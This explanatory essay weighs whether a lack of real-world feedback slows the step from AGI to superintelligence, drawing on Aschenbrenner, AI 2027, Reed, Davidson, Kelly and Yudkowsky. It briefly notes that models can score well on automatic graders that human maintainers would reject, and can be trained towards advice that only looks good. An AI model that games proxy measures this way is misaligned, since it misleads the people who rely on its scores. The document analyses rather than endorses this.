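# Real-world feedback, AI generalisation and the time from AGI to superintelligence

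## The question, and how AI systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best people, or large organisations, in nearly every domain. Some forecasters expect the step from AGI to ASI to take months, and others expect decades. Much of the disagreement is about data, specifically how many times an AI system has to try something in the world and see what happens before it gets good at it.

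Suppose a company has AI systems that can do all the work of its human researchers, and it isolates them in a data centre for a year. They keep the company's chips, code and existing data, and they can train and test as many new AI systems as the chips allow. They have no customers, no chemistry laboratory and no new data from outside. At the end of the year, can the newest system run a large company, or design a drug that works?

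Many people in the AI industry would say yes, or something close to it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that automating AI research is enough, because an AI researcher's work of reading papers, thinking of experiments, coding them and interpreting the results is all done on a computer. Better algorithms have been increasing what a given amount of computing power can do by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. In his scenario, automation takes a leading laboratory from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of 100 million. Chips for experiments stay scarce, so he assumes that progress speeds up only tenfold. That would still fit ten years of gains into one year, an improvement of five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, which he compares to the jump from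 GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argues that superintelligence in other fields would follow, because the resulting systems could work on robotics, medicine and the rest.

AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, follows the same pattern. Expert-level systems automate AI research early in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Over that period, the multiplier on the pace of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by the same group, the AI Futures Project, puts the full automation of coding some three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. This delays the start of the acceleration but does not by itself make the acceleration take longer. Aschenbrenner discusses five possible bottlenecks, from scarce chips to the exhaustion of easy ideas, but does not include a lack of observations from outside the laboratory.

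Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks it belongs at the top. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects that the sealed laboratory would get better and better at its own tests but would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company, because nobody gets good at a kind of problem without having such problems to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similar doubts, though neither he nor Reed doubts that AI can keep improving. Reed claims that superintelligence would come from a long and expensive process of deploying AI across the economy.

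It is also possible to answer yes while accepting much of Reed's argument, as Tom Davidson does in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He argues that the system that leaves the data centre would not yet know how to do most jobs, but would learn so efficiently that a few months of real-world data could be enough. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article on the two camps, concludes that they disagree far more about when superintelligence will arrive than about whether it will.

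### How current systems learn

Today's leading systems are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a network means repeatedly nudging those numbers in whatever direction improves some score. The dispute is mostly about where that score comes from.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token the writer used. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty and repeats the process over tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to Dwarkesh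 Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. This trains the network to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true. A pharmacology textbook contains the results of old experiments, and a network that predicts the book well will learn many of them, but nothing in pretraining corrects the book's errors.

A network that has only been pretrained is good at continuing documents but not very good at doing what people ask. Companies therefore pay people to write examples of good work and train the network to reproduce them. The calculation is the same as before, but the network is now corrected towards the expert's version. These demonstrations are very specific. Dwarkesh Patel found job listings for specialists to convert old files into polished Word documents and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and he estimates that there are at least hundreds of experts behind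 each skill. Davidson notes in the Forethought essay that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. If the bankers share a bad habit, the network will learn that too, since no one waits to see whether the deals made money.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a network without giving it example solutions to imitate. The network attempts a task many times, often hundreds or thousands. A program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which is why it has mostly been used for mathematics and code.

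The automatic method also needs the network to succeed occasionally, so that there is something to reward. If a network solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success if *p* is one in a thousand, but only a 0.1% chance if *p* is one in a million, in which case the network will almost certainly learn nothing. Human demonstrations are the usual way to raise *p* from near zero, so the automatic method still relies on people.

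Longer tasks need more than a question and an answer key. An RL environment is a constructed setting with a built-in score where the network can take many actions in a row, such as a video game or a copy of a software project with a feature missing. The designer decides what can happen in the environment and what earns points, and the corrective signal is only as good as those decisions. The main attraction of these environments is that training can be fast. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, although chess has short, exact rules. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that people who try to rush it will "just produce slop". Reed reports that, according to the environment builder Mechanize, an engineer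 may spend a week on one environment to fix one observed failure.

The last method, in-context learning, changes no parameters. The model learns from its context window, which is the material available to it while it works: the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of the programs it has run. A model shown three invoices in an unfamiliar format will often read the fourth correctly. The corrective signal can be anything in the window, including a real consequence such as an error message or a customer's complaint. This method already needs far less data than training from scratch, but the model loses what it learned when the window is cleared. In-context learning therefore falls short of what researchers call continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment without a separate retraining run.

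### Feedback from reality

Feedback from reality is information about whether an action or prediction worked, produced by the world and not by a model, a simulator or a proxy test. The two tasks outside the data centre show how this differs from much of what people loosely call feedback.

| Kind of signal | Designing a drug | Running a company |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Patients on the drug recover more often than patients on a placebo | Customers pay for the product and the firm stays solvent |
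| Human judgement | A chemist rates the molecule as promising | The board likes the plan |
| Automatic check | Software confirms that the molecule's structure obeys the rules of bonding | The accounts balance |
| Simulated outcome | A program predicts that the molecule will bind to its target | Simulated customers buy the product |

Strictly speaking, only the top row is feedback from reality. A molecule can have the chemist's approval, satisfy the rules and bind well in the simulator, and still poison people.

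The boundaries shift with the task. A mathematical proof that passes a sound proof checker is correct, and no further evidence from the world is needed. If the aim is to write a speech that an audience enjoys, the audience's judgement is the outcome. Software falls in between. Code that passes its tests has actually run, but the people who maintain the project may still reject it. Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software projects, the projects' human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

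Something similar holds for the sealed laboratory, which has no patients or customers but does carry out AI research. When its researchers try a new training method, they run it on real chips and can measure whether the resulting network predicts text better than the last one. The laboratory therefore produces thousands of measured outcomes about AI research. Davidson relies on this when he argues in the Forethought essay that AI companies can directly study and correct their systems' failures at AI research. But the researchers cannot measure from inside the laboratory whether the new system has become better at running a company.

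### What comes out of the door

How much this matters depends on generalisation, which means performing well on tasks or in situations that differ from those in training. Someone who learned to drive in a small hatchback can usually drive a van on the first day, but cannot fly a plane. If skills learned from a year of AI research carried over to drug design as easily as driving skills carry over from a hatchback to a van, the lack of feedback from patients would be a minor problem.

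It also depends on sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's earlier life count as preparation. For language, a person takes in something like 200 million tokens by adulthood, and he estimates that frontier models use close to a million times as many. The low end of his own range for the models, ten trillion tokens, would make the ratio fifty thousand. Either figure leaves a lot of room for improvement, and human learning is evidence that some procedure can do better.

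Davidson's answer rests on the distinction between a trained model and a learning algorithm, which people also illustrate. A physicist cannot practise medicine, but her brain could have learned it with as many years of study. Her knowledge corresponds to a trained model, the product of training. How her brain acquires knowledge corresponds to a learning algorithm, the procedure that produces the model and can start again on a new subject. In software, AlphaZero's training procedure learned both chess and Go, although the network it trained on chess is of little use at Go.

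The sealed laboratory might release only a trained model, expert in AI research and little else, or it might release a much better learning algorithm. Reed's doubts apply fully to the trained model. The algorithm would still need to learn after its release, and how long that took would depend on how much feedback it needed and how fast the world could supply it. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

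### Who would see it coming

The public would get much less warning of a fast transition inside a laboratory than of a slow one through deployment. In AI 2027, the public is already several months behind the companies' internal capabilities, and the same gap would hide much more progress once AI systems were doing the research. There is some recent evidence of how little outsiders can see. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in control of the work.

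The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed. The evidence of a change comes from the unreleased models. Outsiders still cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the public part of the data as a speed-up of about 1.4 times, and she adds that all the measurements come from tasks that are easy to grade. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the work inside the data centre is getting faster, but weak evidence about the company and the drug.

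If Reed is right, the signs would be much more public. AI developers would have to sign contracts for data, put half-competent systems into hospitals and factories, and improve them in front of customers and regulators. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to the laboratories, and that whoever holds good data on real economic activity has more bargaining power than they realise. This advice is sensible if he is right but rather dangerous if Aschenbrenner is, because a government that waited for signs in the wider economy would then find out too late.

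Estimating the time from AGI to superintelligence means answering several questions in order. The first is where to set the end points, since a forecaster who counts a superhuman AI researcher as superintelligence will expect a much shorter interval than one who also requires the drug and the company. The next questions are which facts no system could work out without new observations, however intelligent it was, and how well present systems apply their skills to tasks they have not practised. Where they fall short, the question is whether simulation can replace real-world experience. These answers are needed to estimate how much real feedback a better learning algorithm would still require, and whether automated researchers would run short of data before they found one. The next step is to estimate how long the feedback would take to collect, which could be a few months for some office jobs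 and could be sixty years for a drug meant to slow ageing. The forecast comes last, and it cannot simply add the durations of the stages together, because some of them can run at the same time.

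## Fixing what counts as AGI and as superintelligence

Two forecasters can agree about every event between now and 2045 and still disagree about how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, because they count different events as the arrival of each. Under one pair of definitions, superintelligence even arrives before AGI.

### Where to start the clock

Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can already do. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that meets this definition to be superhuman in many ways from the start, because current models already outperform people at many tasks.

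Other definitions concern learning. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must do tasks or learn to do them, and favours the second kind, partly because learning is easier to measure. A tester can time how long a system takes to learn something new, but a list of everything it should be able to do would be endless.

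A system might do the work of accountants, translators and programmers because its developer bought demonstrations and built practice environments for each job. It may well pass a performance test. But if a city then asked it to dispatch ambulances, a job nobody had prepared it for, it might need a thousand times as much practice as a new human dispatcher. A system with human-level learning would know just as little about dispatching at first, but would become competent after an ordinary period of training.

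A third starting point is based only on AI research. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson uses AI-human parity, the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI developed after 2020. He chooses it because he expects research to start accelerating at roughly that point. A company could reach parity with AIs that are individually worse learners than its staff, because the AIs are more numerous, faster and better read. Davidson expects this to happen, so an AI company could pass his milestone with systems that would do very badly as trainee dispatchers.

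### Where to stop it

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book on the subject, similarly describes an intellect far better than people in virtually every domain of interest. On the natural reading, the standard of comparison is the best individual in each field.

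Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence. Their system must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Testing a system against 20,000 experts would take 200,000 person-years of work, which nobody will ever pay for, and Genewein and colleagues concede that people might not recognise a system that met the standard. A system that was as good as a human expert at nearly everything, but no better, would fall between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

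A definition can also cover AI research alone. Davidson divides the future into three phases. In the first, scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. In the third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy. At the end of the second phase, AI is superintelligent at AI research but may still be mediocre at most other work.

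Under some definitions, superintelligence can come before AGI. OpenAI's charter counts a system as AGI only when it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which on Davidson's account happens in the third phase. A forecaster who used the charter's definition of AGI, but required superintelligence only at AI research, would get a negative time from AGI to superintelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, uses the terms differently again. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of his November 2025 interview with Patel, he uses "superintelligence" to mean a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that can already do every job. He expected it within five to twenty years. If AGI is defined by human-level learning, that is a forecast of something close to AGI, with much of the progress to ASI still to come.

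### Able to learn any job

The dispute about feedback is about how far human-level generalisation is from broad superhuman capability. A bright eighteen-year-old has human-level generalisation. She could become a surgeon, a tax lawyer or a submarine pilot, but she is none of these yet, and however bright she is, it would not be safe to let her operate. An AI system with human-level generalisation would be in a similar position. Having read all the textbooks would give it a real head start, but it would still need something like a surgical residency.

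Human-level generalisation does not guarantee that a system will learn every field, or that it will become better in each than the best people, who started with the same ability to learn and have spent decades using it. The system would have to do both to surpass people in every field.

An AI system has some advantages over the eighteen-year-old that don't require better generalisation. Genewein and colleagues list several, including faster thinking, a much larger working memory and the ability to read several books in seconds. Copying is probably the most important. Once one instance has become a competent surgeon, its developer can have ten thousand the same afternoon, since each copy includes everything the original has learned. But copying only multiplies skills that some instance already has, so copies of a system that has never performed surgery would all be beginners.

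The beginners can each learn a different field, such as surgery, tax law or piloting submarines. After about as long as a person would need to learn one field, the collection has professional skill in all of them, a breadth no human has ever had. The collection still falls short of ASI by either of the broad standards, because in each field some specialist is as good as it is. Speed helps less than one might expect, because a system that thinks fifty times faster than a surgeon will finish the reading fifty times sooner but will still have to wait the usual time for its patients' wounds to heal.

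Pooling experience could make the collection more capable still. If a thousand copies practise surgery and share what they learn, the group might see more operations in a year than any surgeon sees in a career. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a recording of someone else's decisions does not always give a learner what it needs to make such decisions itself.

With enough copies, a developer might reach the standard of large organisations without improving any single copy. Suppose each copy works at expert level and ten times as fast as a person. Twenty thousand copies would then do the 200,000 person-years of work in one year, if they coordinated as well as the human experts and never had to wait for an experiment. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At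 that rate, a developer that could run a thousand such copies could run twenty thousand about sixteen months later.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems running at high speed would amount to superintelligence, but they are less sure which tasks this would work for. Designing an airliner divides into many parts, and a big organisation does it far better than any individual. Chess is harder to divide, and a thousand average players conferring over every move would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen. A group of AI systems would have to beat him to meet the standard for superintelligence, which counts the best that humans can do, individually or in groups. It is also unclear whether near-identical copies gain as much from working together as people with different training do.

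Growth in numbers is one of four pathways from AGI to ASI in the DeepMind report, and the four can run at the same time:

- scaling, meaning more computing power, more data and larger models;
- a paradigm shift, meaning a substantially different way of building AI;
- collectives of many AGI systems, organised like a firm or a market;
- recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

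The four pathways to superintelligence require different things from the real world. A collective of AI systems needs no new learning algorithm, but its members must already know how to do the work. Scaling today's methods requires more data, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A paradigm shift could reduce the experience a system needs for each job, although Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. Recursive improvement, the pathway Davidson and Aschenbrenner rely on, could produce that paradigm shift.

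Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that AI progress will either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. Progress would stop exactly at human level only if several separate obstacles proved insurmountable. This is a decent argument that the gap between AGI and ASI will eventually close, but it gives little basis for estimating whether that will take one year or fifteen.

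### Will the weak spots last?

Current AI is jagged, meaning it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Reed gives the example of models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but cannot come close to practising law. If jaggedness is permanent, AI may never meet a standard that requires superiority in virtually every domain, however powerful it becomes.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that something like this is likely. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them, they reject the idea of a single scale on which AI passes the human level and keeps rising. Two equally sensible scoring systems might give the same machine very different scores for general intelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence" because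 it reaches its results by unfamiliar means and therefore fails in unexpected places. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can make a good classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people wouldn't notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ.

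The argument against a single scale is convincing, but the prediction does not quite follow from it. Different architectures give a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but they do not show that the weakest abilities must be below the human level. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether jaggedness is a basic property of AI or partly an artefact of measuring it against people.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would replace generality as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They define this as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They argue that even people are not general, and give chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen is excellent by human standards, but a fairly simple program plays far better. They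 also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem, and the finding that training one network on competing tasks can make it worse at each. They therefore favour specialised systems, with different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but human work is what matters for forecasting, and there the theorem has little force. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas surgery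 and tax law share language, arithmetic, planning and other skills. The evidence about competing tasks is more relevant, but it counts against putting every skill into one network, not against using one learning algorithm to train separate copies for proteins and laundry. Forecasters could call the result ASI if they count the copies together, but not if they require a single mind.

Davidson and Reed both trace jaggedness to the distribution of training data, but they disagree about the supply of data to fix it. Davidson argues that an efficient learner fills its own gaps once it has the data, and he expects it to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Reed expects jaggedness to last longer than people expect, even after they have adjusted their expectations for this, because the data for most tasks do not yet exist in a usable form.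 Davidson's one-year forecast is for AI that can do most work, and AI that is far better than the best people at all of it would presumably take longer.

### Waiting to learn and waiting for results

Some of the delay that people attribute to AI learning is time spent waiting for experimental results. An experienced oncologist who starts a trial of a new drug may wait years to find out whether patients live longer, even though she was already competent when she designed the trial. A superintelligence testing the same drug would have to wait too. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that an AI may propose a biological mechanism at digital speed but has to confirm it at the speed of chemical reactions and living organisms.

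One way to separate the two kinds of waiting is to ask whether the best imaginable expert, given the same information, would also have to wait. If so, the delay comes from the project itself and should not push back the date assigned to superintelligence. By this test, superintelligence could arrive in 2032 even if Alzheimer's disease had no cure until 2045. The requirement of a tenfold gain in speed also makes sense only for the parts of a task that consist of thinking, because nobody can run a five-year survival study in six months.

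The two kinds of waiting sometimes overlap. If nobody can become an outstanding drug designer without seeing how dozens of drugs fared in patients, then the trials are part of the designer's education as well as part of each project. The years they take would then delay superintelligence, at least in medicine.

### One history with three answers

The dates in the table are invented. They follow the order that Davidson's argument suggests, with AI research first and the rest of the economy later.

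| Date | Event | Definition met |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | AI matches the median person on most existing cognitive tasks | AGI by performance |
| January 2029 | A company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone | AI-human parity |
| October 2029 | AI far surpasses the best people at AI research | ASI at AI research only |
| January 2030 | A new algorithm learns unfamiliar jobs from as little experience as a person needs | AGI by learning |
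| January 2032 | AI far surpasses the best individual in nearly every domain | ASI against individuals |
| July 2034 | AI outperforms groups of tens of thousands of experts on nearly every task | ASI against organisations |
| January 2041 | A drug that AI designed in 2032 passes its final trial | None (a finished project) |

Within the same history, the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on how a forecaster defines the two. The gap is nine months from AI-human parity to superhuman AI research, two years from human-level learning to AI that surpasses the best individuals, and six years and four months from median performance to AI that surpasses large organisations.

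The usual mistake is to change definitions halfway through. Someone calculates the nine months, calls it the time from AGI to superintelligence, and tells a health minister to expect an AI in October 2029 that designs drugs better than anyone alive. In this history, that AI arrives two years and three months later, and the October 2029 system cannot yet learn an unfamiliar job as efficiently as a human trainee. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by measuring from median performance in 2028 to the drug passing its trial in 2041, then presenting those nearly thirteen years as evidence that AI improves slowly.

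Reed accuses the AI 2027 scenario of something like the first version, since it seems to treat automated research as a point after which jaggedness "inexplicably ends". This is a little harsh, because AI 2027 may simply be predicting that general ability will follow research ability within a year, which would not be a confusion. But that is a separate prediction, which needs its own evidence and its own estimate of how long the step takes.

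The most useful interval for estimating how much the need for feedback slows progress starts when AI can learn as well as humans and ends when it surpasses the best individuals in nearly every domain. Starting earlier would include the time needed to invent a better learning algorithm, which depends largely on work inside the laboratory. Ending when AI surpasses the best AI researchers would leave out most of the fields in which feedback is slow.

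## Finding what cannot be known without new observations

An AI system that learned as well as a person could find some of the knowledge it needed in existing libraries and databases, either stated or implied. If it thought fast enough, it might extract that knowledge in an afternoon. The rest would require new observations, made by the system or by someone else. The time from AGI to superintelligence depends heavily on how much of the needed knowledge requires new observations, and people who have thought hard about this disagree sharply.

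### The argument from practice

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can make up for experiments that are missing or slow. His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and predicts that "not much" happens the next day. His main example is ageing. Nobody has run most of the experiments that would explain how cells age, so an AI that read and thought about every existing paper would still not know. Running those experiments would take time, because living things take days, months or years to respond.

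Kelly goes too far when he adds that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a particle collider. In 1964, Peter Higgs and others proposed a new particle by reasoning about existing theories, which was an advance because it told experimenters what to look for. But rival theories did not include the particle, and nobody could be sure which was right until a collider produced it in 2012. In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly says that persistent scientists often beat brilliant ones. This argument is weaker for AI, because an AI system can keep working for as long as its owner pays for the electricity.

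Kelly writes about facts that nobody knows. Reed extends the argument to skills that plenty of people have, and he builds it from three premises:

1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice, because most of what people have written about a job describes the work without recording it.
3. A more sample-efficient algorithm would not help, because for most tasks there is nothing relevant for it to learn from.

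He adds that simulation and synthetic data cannot fill the gap.

Chess illustrates the second premise. AlphaZero learned from games, and Reed says that training a language model to do most jobs is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead. He finds that Anthropic's Claude can write compelling strategy advice for the card game Dominion, because players have posted plenty of it online, but isn't great at playing the game. Its training rewarded text that looked like good advice, whether or not following the advice would win games. Software is the exception because the text of a program is the work itself, and programmers have published an enormous amount of it. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing AI coding to its current level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, even with today's talent and chips. He thinks that most other jobs are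 in that position now.

The third premise is that even an algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example learns nothing if it has no examples. Reed also doubts that algorithms have improved as much as people say, and cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the industry's gains per unit of computing to better data.

For running a company, though, some relevant data exists. Decades of annual reports, court documents and share prices show what thousands of firms planned and how it turned out. These records leave out most of what a chief executive does all day, and reading them wouldn't be enough to prepare someone for the job. But an algorithm that made a thousand times better use of them could still learn a lot. Reed's conclusion therefore holds without qualification only for work that has left no data. For other work, it depends on how much a better algorithm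 could learn from indirect evidence, which is an empirical question.

It also matters whether nobody has the missing knowledge or people have it but haven't recorded it. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong with a similar thesis to Reed's, gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they did not know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals. The Inuit knew how to do both, so the explorers could have asked them instead of experimenting. Thousands of people likewise have many of the skills that Reed finds missing, such as closing an investment round, and an AI company could pay them to be recorded at work. That would be slow and expensive, but a company with more money could record more people at once.

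Recordings of experts would mostly help an AI system to match the experts. To do better than all of them, it would usually have to try things they had not tried and find out whether those things worked. AlphaZero could do both by playing against itself, because the rules of chess determine who wins. *Limits to Learning* makes the same observation about Go, where self-play supplied practically unlimited data and only the size of the network limited the program. Negotiation has no comparable rules for determining whether a new tactic has worked, so a negotiator could not learn this through self-play alone.

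The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a general version of the argument in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He writes that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". Alexander, a blogger, replies that AI systems keep getting better at nearly everything together. He says the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without being trained specifically for those tasks. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepts that AI will be worse than people at some things for a while, but expects even its weakest skills to pass the human level as it keeps improving.

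This counts against Reed's first premise, though perhaps less than it seems to. Each generation of models has also trained on more data covering more skills, so scores on different skills could rise together even if every skill came from practice. General ability also can't replace a missing fact. A future model might be more intelligent than any oncologist and still lack the result of a trial that nobody has run.

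### What a strong reasoner could do with existing data

An AI system might overtake every expert without running new experiments, by combining what different experts know. No person has read more than a small fraction of the scientific literature. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, who lose circulation in their fingers, have unusually viscous blood. Researchers in the two fields hardly read each other's work. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. The published papers were enough to suggest the hypothesis, but it took a trial to find out whether it was true.

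Existing data is sometimes enough to answer a new question. In the essay, Kelly quotes, with disbelief, a scenario in which an AI solves a version of the protein-folding problem in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved a related version, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure it. DeepMind did not need to measure any new proteins, but it did need well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years working out. Both sides can therefore cite AlphaFold 2 as evidence.

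The AI researcher David Rein goes much further, claiming that an ideal learning algorithm could reach superintelligence on the data people have already collected. Herbie Bradley, whose posts Reed credits with an earlier version of his own argument, rejects the idea that a system can keep improving inside an AI laboratory without depending on anything outside it. Rein's claim is hard to judge without some idea of what an ideal algorithm could do, and the best-known attempt to convey this is a short story.

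In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines an Earth where one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, and each change carries one bit of information. The flickering stops after six or seven weeks. The whole message is 4,194,304 bits long, about half a megabyte, and has the statistical structure of a picture. After years of work, two theories survive. Either the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and within 128 bits everyone can see that it fits the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. Millennia later, people have worked out enough about the senders, who are slow and not very bright, to trick them.

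Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his evidence. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal procedure that starts with every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Nobody can run the procedure, because it would need infinite computing power, but Yudkowsky uses it to show how much could in principle be inferred from the evidence.

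The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that no intelligence could get that far from a few frames. A few frames might show that the apple speeds up at a constant rate, but not why. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. Two apples in the same shot would show no sign of this, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than another apple's gravity pulls on it from half a metre away. A webcam would not show that the Earth is a huge mass either. Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance sealed off from draughts to measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory. titotal also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics,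 made with code that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, and titotal asks whether it would have any reason to believe it. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the story makes a more modest claim, about gravity as Galileo understood it, meaning constant acceleration, and titotal agrees that a few frames could reveal that much. The story itself is closer to titotal's view on the need for new observations than its moral suggests. A planet full of geniuses studies the first picture for ten years without being able to choose between two theories, and the second picture settles the question almost at once. After the third, they have to make a major revision. But the fourth adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected, so they learn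 most of what they know by making good use of three observations.

### Counting observations

How few observations could settle a question? Yudkowsky gives the theoretical limit: one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If one of a million equally likely hypotheses is true, each ideal yes-or-no observation halves the list, and since

log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

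twenty observations are enough. That is a startlingly small number, and it is the main reason to take Rein's claim seriously.

Real observations are sometimes wrong. If each answer is wrong at random with probability *e*, it carries at most

1 − *H*(*e*) bits, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*)

Dividing 19.9 by this figure gives the minimum number of observations needed to pick out one hypothesis from a million. A researcher needs somewhat more to be very confident.

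| Chance that each answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Minimum number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 690 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | about 69,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

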